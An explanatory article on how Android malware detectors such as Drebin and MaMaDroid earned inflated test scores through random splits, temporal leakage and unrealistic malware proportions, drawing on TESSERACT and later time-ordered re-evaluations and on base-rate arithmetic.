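# What the inflated accuracy of Android malware detectors shows about machine learning benchmarks

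## What a detector's test score is supposed to show

Android malware is harmful software for phones and tablets that run Google's Android operating system. Some of it sends text messages to premium numbers, some copies private data to a remote server, and some takes full control of the device. Since 2012, researchers have proposed hundreds of programs that use machine learning to tell such apps from harmless ones, known as goodware. As in almost all machine learning, they collect examples of both kinds, fit a classifier to some of them, and count how often it labels the others correctly. *The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) puts the typical published result at around 95% on a measure called F1, defined below. Re-tests under more realistic conditions gave much lower scores.

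The gap is relevant outside computer security because most of machine learning measures progress with benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases with a fixed scoring rule. According to *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), when a new method beats older ones on test data kept back from training, researchers assume that it would also do better on real problems that resemble the benchmark. Outsiders could check that assumption for Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) chose Android for their re-test in *TESSERACT* because they could get millions of apps with dates attached and could rebuild published detectors well enough to reproduce the original scores.

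### From an app to a vector

An Android app comes as a single archive file, called an app package, whose name ends in .apk. A detector uses two parts of it. The first is the manifest, which every app must include. It lists the hardware the app needs, the permissions it requests (such as permission to send text messages), the names of its components, and the "intents" it listens for, which are system messages such as the notice that the phone has finished starting up. The second is the program itself, compiled into a compact form called dex code. A disassembler can recover the app's API calls, which are calls to functions that Android provides, and any web addresses in the code.

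Reading all this without running the app is called static analysis. Dynamic analysis, which is slower, involves running the app and watching what it does. Tegegn and Rubin reviewed 158 published detectors and found that 82% use static analysis alone. Of the 158, 52% use API calls and 46% use permissions.

The best-known example is *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which extracts eight sets of text strings from each app, four from the manifest and four from the code. Every distinct string in the collection becomes one feature. Each app is then represented as a vector of roughly 545,000 entries, nearly all of them 0, with a 1 for each string the app contains.

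The classifier on top is a linear support vector machine. It gives each feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of the features it contains:

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

Drebin flags an app as malware if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The training algorithm picks the weights so that malware and goodware fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary, with the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest apps. For FakeInstaller, a family of malware that sends premium text messages, the features with the largest weights are a call that sends text messages (1.12), the permission to send them (0.84), the telephony hardware entry (0.57), a second sending call (0.52) and the permission to read the phone's state (0.50). Together they add 3.55 to an app's score.

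Those weights look sensible, though the algorithm learns them only from two sets of apps and a list of strings. It can use any string that separates the sets, whether or not the string has anything to do with harm. For another family, GoldDream, the feature with the second-largest weight is the name of one particular web server, which is an excellent cue for as long as the attackers keep using that server.

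### How Drebin and MaMaDroid earned their scores

Arp and colleagues gathered 131,611 apps between August 2010 and October 2012. Nearly three quarters came from Google's own store, and the rest came from Chinese and Russian markets, websites, malware forums and security blogs. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file, and counted an app as malware if at least two of ten selected engines flagged it. They removed adware as a borderline case, which left 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malware samples. According to the Drebin project, the malware belongs to 179 families, groups of samples that share an origin and much of their code. The twenty largest families contain more than four fifths of the malware.

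The Drebin paper split the apps at random, two thirds for training and one third for testing, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Drebin detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the goodware. At the same rate of false alarms, three earlier methods detected between 10% and 50% of the malware. Drebin also detected more malware than nine of the ten antivirus engines, although the engines raised fewer false alarms (0 to 0.3%).

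A confusion matrix, a table that counts apps by their true class and the class the detector assigns them, shows what such figures mean. The one here uses Drebin's two rates and roughly its ratio of 22 goodware apps to every malware sample.

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malware apps | 94 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) |
| 2,200 goodware apps | 22 false positives (FP) | 2,178 true negatives (TN) |

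The standard measures follow from the four counts:

- Recall, the share of malware caught, is TP / (TP + FN) = 94 / 100 = 0.94. Security papers often call it the detection rate.
- The false-positive rate, the share of goodware wrongly flagged, is FP / (FP + TN) = 22 / 2,200 = 0.01.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is TP / (TP + FP) = 94 / 116 = 0.81.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.81 × 0.94 / (0.81 + 0.94) = 0.87.

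Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 98.8% here. It is a poor guide, since a detector that never flagged anything would reach 95.7%. That detector's F1 would be zero, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. But precision uses both rows of the table, so it changes with the number of malware apps in the test set even if the detector behaves exactly as before, and F1 changes with it. Recall and the false-positive rate each use only one row. The same table gives a recall of 94% at a 1% false-positive rate and an F1 of 0.87.

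MaMaDroid supplied the most striking F1 score. Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2016), in *MaMaDroid*, worried that individual API functions come and go with each Android release, so that a detector built on them ages quickly. They therefore replaced each call in an app's code by the package it belongs to (java.lang, for instance), a grouping that changes less often. They worked out which calls can follow which, and computed the probability that a call to package $j$ leads to a call to package $k$:

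$$P_{jk} = \frac{O_{jk}}{\sum_i O_{ji}}$$

Here $O_{jk}$ counts how often $k$ comes after $j$. A model in which the next step depends only on the present one is called a Markov chain. With 340 possible packages, it yields 340² = 115,600 features per app. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classifies the apps.

Mariconti and colleagues reported F1 scores of "up to 99%" in their abstract. In their same-period tests, the package version of their detector scored from 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the pairing of malware and goodware collections. The 0.99 came from pairing 15,417 malware samples dated June 2013 to March 2014 with 2,568 popular apps downloaded from Google's store in March 2016. So 86% of the apps were malware, and the two classes came from different years. The abstract also gives average F1 scores of 87% one year after training and 73% after two.

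### What a random split assumes

The 0.99 is a cross-validation score. Mariconti and colleagues merged the two collections, shuffled them and split them into ten equal parts. They trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth, repeated this until each part had been the test set once, and averaged the ten results. Drebin's ten random splits are nearly the same procedure. Both guard against a classifier that has merely memorised its training data, and they use scarce data well.

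Test scores rest on the assumption that training and test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution (abbreviated i.i.d.). If that holds, the error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on further cases from that distribution, and differs from it only by chance. Each of Drebin's test sets contained about 1,835 malware samples, so the standard error of a 94% detection rate is $\sqrt{0.94 \times 0.06 / 1835}$, or about half a percentage point, which is too small to explain large drops on re-test.

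Both halves of the assumption are doubtful for malware. Samples from one family are variants of each other, so they are hardly independent draws. Arp and colleagues found that Drebin had difficulty detecting a family when they removed all of it from the training data, but that putting just ten of its samples back raised average detection by more than 25 percent. Their malware came from 179 families, most of it from twenty, so a random split rarely tests a detector on a family missing from its training data. Attackers also change their methods, so next year's malware comes from a different distribution, which is called distribution shift.

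### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim drawn from it. It is a property of the inference, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and nearly worthless for a broad one. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) applies this concept from social science to classifiers such as malware detectors, and uses an older definition by Shadish and colleagues, "the approximate truth of an inference".

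Internal validity, as Liao and colleagues use the term, is the soundness of a result within a single benchmark. A result lacks it if the test set shares items with the training data, or if the rival method it is compared with was not tuned. External validity is the extent to which the result carries over to other data and to the broader task that the benchmark stands for. Readers from medicine or economics may know internal validity in a different sense, since in a randomised trial it concerns cause. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) phrases the question as "Did AI access cause the difference?" A detector test has no treatment group, so Liao and colleagues' definition is the one that applies.

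A construct is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence, mathematical reasoning or the maliciousness of an app. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the classic formulation to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 and describes its two core checks. Different tests of one construct should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity).

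Anglin points out that a trained classifier can lose the intended construct at two steps, when the construct is turned into labels and when the model learns from those labels to make predictions. Drebin counted an app as harmful if at least two of ten antivirus engines flagged it, then learned 545,000 weights from those labels. The problem also appears outside security. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

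### From the score to the claim

Anglin also describes a more thorough way to assess validity, developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, which is to write down the intended interpretation of a score, list every assumption it requires, and then examine the weakest. Drebin's test directly supports the modest claim that, among apps gathered in the same way between 2010 and 2012, the detector flags about 94% of those that at least two of ten engines flag, and about 1% of the rest. A phone owner or an app store wants to know whether the detector will catch malware in use. Getting from "F1 of 0.99 on this test set" to that claim requires at least the following assumptions, each of which later work found to be false for at least some published detectors.

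1. The test resembles use, in period and in proportion. A detector in use meets apps that are newer than its training data, and most of them are harmless. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained on older apps, tested on newer ones and set the share of malware at 10%, Drebin's F1 came out at 0.58 and MaMaDroid's at 0.32.

2. The test items are new to the model. Arp and colleagues remark that members of one family are often the same repackaged app with slight changes, which means that a random split can leave near-copies on both sides. Tegegn and Rubin list duplicate samples among the known faults of the field's evaluations, and controlled for them in their own.

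3. The intended property earns the score. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues, in *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*, complain that evaluations report how many apps a model gets right and neglect why anyone should rely on it. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately silly classifier that looks only at an app's package name, the identifier its developer chose for it. It did about as well as the leading detectors, and sometimes better. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a detector has picked up anything about malicious behaviour.

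4. The labels are right. Mariconti and colleagues went through 114 "malware" samples that one version of MaMaDroid had missed and found that no engine on VirusTotal flagged 18% of them. Those were probably harmless apps that had strayed into the malware collection, in which case the detector was right and lost points for it. Label errors can push a score in either direction.

5. The comparison with rivals is fair. This one supports a slightly different claim, that a new detector is an advance on the old ones, but that is the claim most papers are written to make. Tegegn and Rubin ran six detectors on 18 pairs of training and test sets, and every detector beat the others on some measure in at least one pair. If the choice of apps can reorder the ranking like that, scores from papers that used different apps say little about which detector is better.

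A detector can fail on several of these at once, and that seems to be normal. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such faults and checks 30 papers from leading security conferences for them. Drebin's first and last authors were part of the group that wrote it. Every paper checked had at least three of the faults. Unrepresentative data was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and training on information unavailable in practice was at least partly present in 73%.

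## Training on the future and testing on the past

Drebin's ten random splits and MaMaDroid's cross-validation both began by shuffling the apps, regardless of date. If a collection runs from January 2014 to December 2016, randomly drawn training and test sets both contain apps from all 36 months. When the detector labels an app from February 2014, it has already trained on apps from 2015 and 2016, which no detector in use in February 2014 could have done. This fault, in which training includes information from after the date of a test case, is called temporal leakage.

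### What a shuffle lets a detector learn

Suppose a malware family first appears in March 2016 and five of its variants end up in the collection. In tenfold cross-validation, each app is in the training set for nine of the ten rounds, so when one variant is tested, most or all of the other four are usually in the training set. The variants share a server address, a few component names and an unusual combination of permissions, and training gives those features large weights. The fifth variant has the same features, so its score passes the threshold. This counts as detecting new malware, though the detector has only matched the variant to others from the same family.

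If a share $q$ of the apps goes into the test set and a family has $n$ samples, the probability that a tested sample has no relative in training is about

$$q^{\,n-1}$$

When a test app belongs to a family of five samples, the probability that none of the other four is in the training set is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, under tenfold cross-validation. Drebin's splits tested on a third of the apps, which raises the probability to (1/3)⁴, or one in 81. If the family first appeared after 2014, the probability is 1 for a detector trained at the end of that year. Pendlebury and colleagues likewise argue that cross-validation will probably put at least one sample of every family into training, while a detector in use keeps encountering families that were absent from its training data.

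Malware is much easier to detect when the training data includes even a few samples from the same family, as the Drebin paper found when it put ten samples of a missing family back into training. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that sort apps into five categories, such as adware, trojan and benign, using a graph of which function calls which. The best of these reach more than 94% accuracy on the usual test set. The new test set kept the same categories but replaced the malware family within each one, so that the adware, for instance, was StartApp where the training data had Airpush. Accuracy fell by up to 45%. The test does not involve dates, so unfamiliar families alone are enough to cause a large drop.

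Malware families are the main route for leakage, but harmless apps probably contribute too. Each Android release adds API functions, and developers of harmless apps adopt them. A detector trained on apps from 2016 learns what harmless apps looked like that year, which helps it avoid false alarms on other apps from 2016.

### Three ways for the data to change

A time-ordered split would make no difference if apps stayed the same. To say what changes, it helps to write $x$ for the features of an app and $y$ for its label, malware or goodware. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

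$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Distribution shift means that $P(x,y)$ differs between training and use. There are three textbook cases, depending on which factor moves.

- Covariate shift: $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. New combinations of features appear, but any given combination still calls for the same label as before.
- Label shift: $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Malware becomes rarer or more common, while malware and goodware each look as they did. A fixed detector keeps its recall and its false-positive rate, and only its precision moves.
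- Concept shift: $P(y \mid x)$ changes. The same features now call for a different label. This would happen if antivirus companies began to flag an advertising library that they used to tolerate, since every app containing the library would change sides.

Papers use different names for these shifts. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) treats "distribution shift", "distribution drift", "concept shift" and "concept drift" as interchangeable, and malware papers commonly call all of it "concept drift". Tran and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for cases where the class shares also stay fixed, and use "domain shift" where both $P(x)$ and $P(y)$ change.

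The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Under pure covariate shift, old examples remain correct, but none lie in the region where the new apps fall. Under concept shift, old examples become misleading, and only new labels help. Real malware causes both kinds of shift. A new family changes $P(x \mid y)$ for the malware class, which changes $P(x)$, and it also changes $P(y \mid x)$ wherever the new samples resemble known goodware.

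### The first tests in date order

Two groups worked out the basic rule before TESSERACT. At the University of Luxembourg, Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues argued in *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications: History Matters!* that a detector's success depends on the quality of its training data and on whether the test data suit the classifier. In *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (2015), the same group reported that training on a random set of known malware, as many published assessments did, significantly biases the results. Pendlebury and colleagues credit the Luxembourg group with the new finding that knowledge of the future inflates scores, but say it proposed no way to compare detectors when tests take time into account. The group then built AndroZoo, the public archive of dated apps on which nearly all the later re-tests depend.

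Brad Miller and colleagues stated the same rule in 2016, that every training sample must be older than every test sample. But they treated the test period as one block, and the resulting single average hides any decline within that period. They also found that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, because engines later flag some apps that they initially passed.

That delay allows another form of leakage. A training app from December 2014 may have a label from 2018, which an analyst training a detector in January 2015 would not have had. Waiting for verdicts to settle makes the labels more accurate but the experiment less realistic. TESSERACT's rules cover the dates of apps but not of labels, so even its time-ordered scores may be slightly inflated.

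### TESSERACT's experiment

For the full study, published in 2019, Pendlebury and colleagues sampled 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2016. Of these, 116,993 were goodware, which no engine on VirusTotal flagged, and 12,735 were malware, which at least four engines flagged. They left out apps flagged by one to three engines. They dated each app by the time stamp on its dex code and checked about 25,000 of the dates against the day VirusTotal first received the file. Malware made up 10% of the collection overall and between 8% and 12% of each month's apps.

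Holding that share steady removes label shift from the experiment, so any difference in the scores must come from changes in what malware and goodware look like or from how the test divides them.

They first reproduced the published results. Their version of Drebin scored an F1 of about 0.94 on Drebin's own data and 0.91 on the new collection under cross-validation. Then they varied the periods from which training and test apps came. These are the F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and test:

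| Source of training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Drebin loses 33 points and MaMaDroid 51. The backwards test, which trains a detector on later apps and tests it on earlier ones, helps to show why. Because the training data includes some late variants of old families, the detector does better than in the realistic order, as expected. But it does much worse than under a random split, which puts apps from the same months in both the training and test sets. A random split therefore seems to help both by supplying knowledge of later families and by removing the time gap between training and test apps. For MaMaDroid, removing the gap seems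 to account for more of the advantage.

The mismatched-period test reproduces a fault in MaMaDroid's original evaluation, where the 0.99 score came from malware dated 2013 and 2014 and goodware dated 2016. Any API function that Android introduced between those years can appear only in the goodware, so a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones. In the re-test, this mismatch raised MaMaDroid's score from a realistic 0.32 to 0.65, even though the malware in the test set was newer than the malware in the training set. Keeping the training apps older than the test apps in one class is therefore not enough. This is also a reason for caution about MaMaDroid's published ageing results (0.87 after one year and 0.73 after two). Those tests did train on older apps and test on newer ones, but Pendlebury and colleagues count that as the only rule they followed.

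They state two rules about time. The first is the one that Allix's and Miller's groups had already found:

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j) \quad \text{for every training app } s_i \text{ and every test app } s_j$$

The second rule, which is new, is that malware and goodware within each slot of the test period, such as a month, must come from the same span of time. The same should hold for the training data, though a violation there does less harm. It doesn't bias the measurement, but the detector may learn to rely on cues unrelated to malware. A third rule concerns the proportion of malware rather than dates.

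### Missed malware and stale training data

F1 doesn't show which kind of error grows. Over the two test years, Drebin raised 965 false alarms and missed 3,851 malware samples, while MaMaDroid raised 274 false alarms and missed 5,689. Drebin's monthly precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.48, while MaMaDroid's averaged 0.77 and 0.20. An ageing detector mostly fails by missing malware, and these errors are harder to spot because a phone's owner notices a false alarm but not malware that the detector has passed.

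Retraining experiments in the same study largely answer two objections to comparing the random split with the time-ordered one. The first is that the training sets differ in size. Cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the collection, about 117,000 apps, while training on 2014 alone uses roughly half that number. The second is that the apps of 2015 and 2016 might be harder to classify. In one experiment, Pendlebury and colleagues added each month's apps, correctly labeled, to the training data before testing on the next month. On the same test apps, Drebin's average F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68.

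Full retraining increases the amount of data as well as its freshness. But in another run they labeled only the 1% of each month's apps that the detector was least certain about. This added 709 apps over two years to a training set of more than 50,000. (Miller estimates that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand, so this would take about nine days.) It still raised Drebin to 0.71 and MaMaDroid to 0.46. So small an increase in data can hardly explain that improvement, so stale training data looks like the main cause of the drop. The gap that remains for Drebin after full retraining, 0.82 against 0.91, is a rough upper limit on how much a random split gains by training on apps from the same month as the test apps or later.

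### Area Under Time

One F1 for a two-year test period depends on how many apps fall into each month, and says nothing about the course of the decline. Pendlebury and colleagues compute the score month by month and summarise the resulting curve by the area under it, which they call Area Under Time (AUT):

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_{N-1}}{N-1}, \qquad m_k = \frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

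Here $f$ is the chosen measure, such as F1, $N$ is the number of test months, $f_k$ is the score in month $k$, and $m_k$ is the average of $f_k$ and $f_{k+1}$. Dividing by $N-1$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

A detector whose F1 over four months is 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 has an AUT of 0.60, which is the mean of the averages for neighbouring months (0.80, 0.60 and 0.40). A second detector that scores 0.60 in all four months has the same AUT. The first is better for someone who retrains every month or two, and the second for someone who never retrains. Papers therefore need to report the monthly curve as well as AUT. The TESSERACT team said they were working on using the slope of the curve to distinguish detectors with similar AUT.

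The 0.58 and 0.32 in the table are AUT values for F1 over 24 months. A third detector, a neural network that takes Drebin's features as input, reached 0.64. MaMaDroid had the best result of the three in the original papers. In cross-validation with realistic proportions, the network and Drebin scored about the same. When the detectors were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, the network did best over the two years, although Drebin beat it for the first few months. So the choice of split affects which detector looks best, as well as lowering all the scores. The team warns against concluding from one such comparison that deep learning generally holds up better over time.

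In the extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) doubled the collection to 259,230 apps, again with about 10% malware. They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. They kept Drebin and the neural network but dropped MaMaDroid because they thought its performance was too limited. They still found losses of up to 50% for well-known detectors. The shift over time was less pronounced for malware in Windows programs and PDF files, which they also studied.

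### Longer records, from 2013 to 2025

Datasets that span three or five years are too short to show whether the decline continues, levels off or reverses. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,008,381 Android apps dated 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no valid entries. They trained four standard classifiers on Drebin-style features from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on the final month of each of those years as a baseline and on two later periods to measure ageing. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 858,859 apps from the same span, training on 2013 only and using 2014 as the baseline. They described each app by static features like Drebin's, by its behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and by its function calls.

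The results below are for LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Each figure is an average over the years in its column.

| | Baseline | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues: F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Haque and colleagues: malware missed | under 2% | 51% | 64% |
| Haque and colleagues: goodware wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Kamol and colleagues: F1, static features | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
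| Kamol and colleagues: F1, sandbox behaviour | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Kamol and colleagues: F1, function calls | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

As in TESSERACT, the detector becomes less likely to flag goodware and far more likely to miss malware. Label shift can't be the whole explanation, because it would have left recall unchanged. The errors are consistent with turnover among malware families. Haque and colleagues counted 1,380 families in their data, along with about 150,000 samples that belong to none, and found only ten families that appear in every year through 2024.

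Haque and colleagues report that yearly F1 scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, and they interpret the drops as signs of large shifts in the data. But the sampling may explain part of these drops. They aimed for equal numbers of malware and goodware, but malware was scarce in 2017 and from 2023 on, and that scarcity lowers F1 by itself.

In these tests, detectors that watched what apps do in a sandbox decayed too, so the problem isn't limited to detectors that rely on text strings. Features based on function calls lasted no longer, although MaMaDroid had grouped calls by package in the hope that their patterns would outlast the names of individual functions. McNdroid's graph features are built differently, so this is only weak evidence against MaMaDroid's idea. Combining all or some of the three views helped in the last period, where LightGBM's F1 rose to 0.48. The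 combination had scored 0.40 on 2016 and 2017, so the decline is not steady. Scores also vary widely from year to year, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points in most of the later averages.

Kamol and colleagues also measured the shift in $P(x)$ directly by comparing each feature's distribution in a given year with its distribution in 2013, separately for malware and goodware. The goodware had shifted further. This is surprising because the rate of false alarms fell, which Haque and colleagues attributed to goodware behaving more consistently over time. Both findings can hold, since goodware may change a great deal and still stay on the harmless side of the decision boundary, while a smaller change moves malware across it. The size of a shift in $P(x)$ is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a detector has lost.

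The two studies come from overlapping teams at the University of Texas at El Paso and both draw on AndroZoo, so they are not independent evidence. Haque and colleagues built their list of features from the training portions of all the years together, so strings from 2025 influenced how a detector trained on 2013 and 2014 represents an app. Kamol and colleagues built their list of static features from 2013 alone, expressly to prevent temporal leakage. Later data can leak into an experiment through the choice of features even when the classifier is fitted only to earlier apps.

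### Does monthly retraining solve the problem?

A detector can be retrained regularly instead of being left unchanged for ten years, and TESSERACT's retraining results were encouraging. Herzog and colleagues tested retraining more strictly, using ten detectors and Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024 with one malware sample for every nine harmless apps. Each detector started with a year of fully labeled apps. Every month it classified the new apps, received the correct labels for the 400 it was least certain about, and was updated with them.

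They summarised the trend as the median of the slopes between every pair of months, a measure that one unusual month cannot distort. Over 30 months, every method's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, or roughly 10 to 19 points a year. The best average F1 was 0.44, and Drebin's was 0.30.

Part of the problem is choosing which apps to label. The 400 apps the detector was least certain about made up about 12% of a month's arrivals on average, and for the best method they included 31% of its mistakes. That is better than picking at random, but more than two thirds of the errors were among apps the detector classified with more confidence. Those errors are not corrected, so the detector cannot learn from them in its next update.

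Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on older collections, and found that F1 stayed flat on one and rose for almost every method on another. How F1 changes over time therefore depends heavily on the data, even when detectors are trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. Kamol and colleagues tested an updating method by Chen and colleagues, again with 400 labels a month. On static features, F1 still fell from 0.96 to 0.87 to 0.71 across their three periods, but this was a large improvement on a detector that never updates.

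### The same problem outside security

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem in other fields at about the same time. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks from 2021, tests models on data from hospitals, wildlife cameras or years that are absent from the training data. Wild-Time followed in 2022 with datasets split by date, including some for classifying news and predicting the outcomes of hospital patients. Both are now dated, but they spread the practice of reporting a score on familiar data next to a score on shifted data. AnoShift, a 2022 benchmark for anomaly detection, divided its test data into a baseline, a near period and a far period, and Haque and colleagues took their three-part design from it. For language models, the concern about dates is now largely whether a benchmark's answers were already online when the training data were gathered.

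The size of the effect varies considerably between fields, so it would be a mistake to apply TESSERACT's 33 or 51 points to another one. Pendlebury and colleagues expect a smaller effect in image and text classification than in Android malware. A photograph of a cat from 2014 still shows what cats look like, whereas malware developers change their programs to evade detection.

### When a random split is the right test

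A split is right if it imitates how people will use the model. Suppose an app store has an archive of a million old apps, has its analysts label a random tenth of them, and wants a classifier to label the rest. The training and test cases then come from the same distribution, so a random split of the labeled apps reproduces the task. The classifier can train on apps newer than those in the test set, because all the apps exist before anyone trains it. A random split is also right when the things being measured barely change over the life of the model.

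A random split is also useful as a baseline. A time-ordered F1 of 0.58 could mean that a detector ages badly or that it was never any good. Drebin's F1 of 0.91 on a random split of the same collection suggests ageing. For a detector that somebody updates every month, the appropriate test is to train on data up to one month, test on the next, and repeat a month later, using no more labels than the analysts could supply in that time.

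A random split cannot fix flaws in the dataset being split. Pendlebury and colleagues point out that even an analyst who only wants to know how a detector would perform if nothing changed must draw malware and goodware from the same period, and in the proportions found in real use. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from an evaluation that met neither condition.

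## Testing with far too much malware

MaMaDroid scored 0.99 on a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. Most apps in the real world are harmless, so a detector in use has far more chances to raise a false alarm than it had in that test.

### From recall and false alarms to precision

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of malware among the apps a detector meets. Let $R$ be its recall and $F$ its false-positive rate. Out of $N$ apps, $\pi N$ are malware, and the detector flags $R \pi N$ of them. It also flags $F(1-\pi)N$ harmless apps. Precision is the first number of alarms divided by the total, and $N$ cancels:

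$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With Drebin's published rates, a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 100,000 apps give these results:

| Share of malware | Malware flagged | Goodware flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 47,000 | 500 | 99% | 0.96 |
| One in ten | 9,400 | 900 | 91% | 0.93 |
| One in a hundred | 940 | 990 | 49% | 0.64 |
| One in a thousand | 94 | 999 | 9% | 0.16 |

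The detector is equally good in every row. From the first row to the last, false alarms only double, but correct alarms fall by a factor of 500.

The same formula is easier to use when written as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right alarms}}{\text{wrong alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{R}{F}$$

Drebin's recall is 94% and its false-positive rate is 1%, so $R/F$ is 94 and an alarm multiplies the odds that an app is malware by 94. If one app in a thousand is malware, those odds start at 1 to 999, and a flagged app is still probably harmless. For a detector with high recall, most alarms are wrong once the base rate drops below the false-positive rate. At that base rate of one in a thousand, raising Drebin's recall to 100% would lift precision only from 8.6% to 9.1%, while cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% would lift precision to 48%.

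### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to programs that search a computer network's logs for intrusions. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a small site whose logs contain 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two correct ones.

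Axelsson assumed these numbers rather than measuring them, and called the probabilities subjective. But he compared the requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best came close to meeting the requirement. He also cited research on power station and factory operators, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

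He advised measuring false alarms against the number of intrusions expected rather than the number of harmless events. Drebin's 1% false alarm rate sounds small because it is a share of the goodware. If one app in a thousand is malware, that rate produces about ten false alarms for every malicious app.

### What 90% malware did to the scores

Pendlebury and colleagues varied the share of malware in training and testing separately to measure the effect on Android detectors. All the F1 scores below come from their time-ordered split.

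| Malware in training | Malware in test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With 90% malware in both sets, MaMaDroid appears to have aged hardly at all. A useful comparison is a rule that calls every app malware. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the base rate, so its F1 is

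$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Labelling every app as malware gives an F1 score of 0.947 when 90% of the test set is malware and 0.18 when 10% is. MaMaDroid's 0.96 is therefore about one point better than using no detector, and Drebin's 0.94 is slightly worse. Even on a balanced test set, the rule scores 0.67.

In the second row, testing on 90% malware barely raised the scores of the two detectors trained on 10%, because both missed so much malware. As the share of malware in the test set nears 100%, precision approaches 1 and F1 approaches $2R/(1+R)$, where $R$ is recall. MaMaDroid's average recall in this setting was 0.20, which limits its F1 to about 0.33, the score it got.

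The large jump also requires a training set full of malware. When the training set contains little goodware, a classifier trained to minimize errors adds few by misclassifying it, so its boundary shifts and it flags more apps. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the last two rows of the table. A recall of about 97% and a false-positive rate of about 50% would give MaMaDroid its F1 scores of 0.30 and 0.96, so it seems to have scored 0.96 while flagging half of all harmless apps. For Drebin, the corresponding recall and false-positive rate are 91% and 24%.

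Too much malware in the data also hides how detectors get worse over time. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 on the time-ordered split. With 10% in both, its score fell from 0.83 to 0.32. A researcher who put the apps in time order but kept the high proportion of malware could have concluded that time doesn't matter.

Pendlebury and colleagues' third rule is that the share of malware in the test set, $\delta$, should be close to the estimated share in the wild, $\hat{\sigma}$:

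$$\delta \simeq \hat{\sigma}$$

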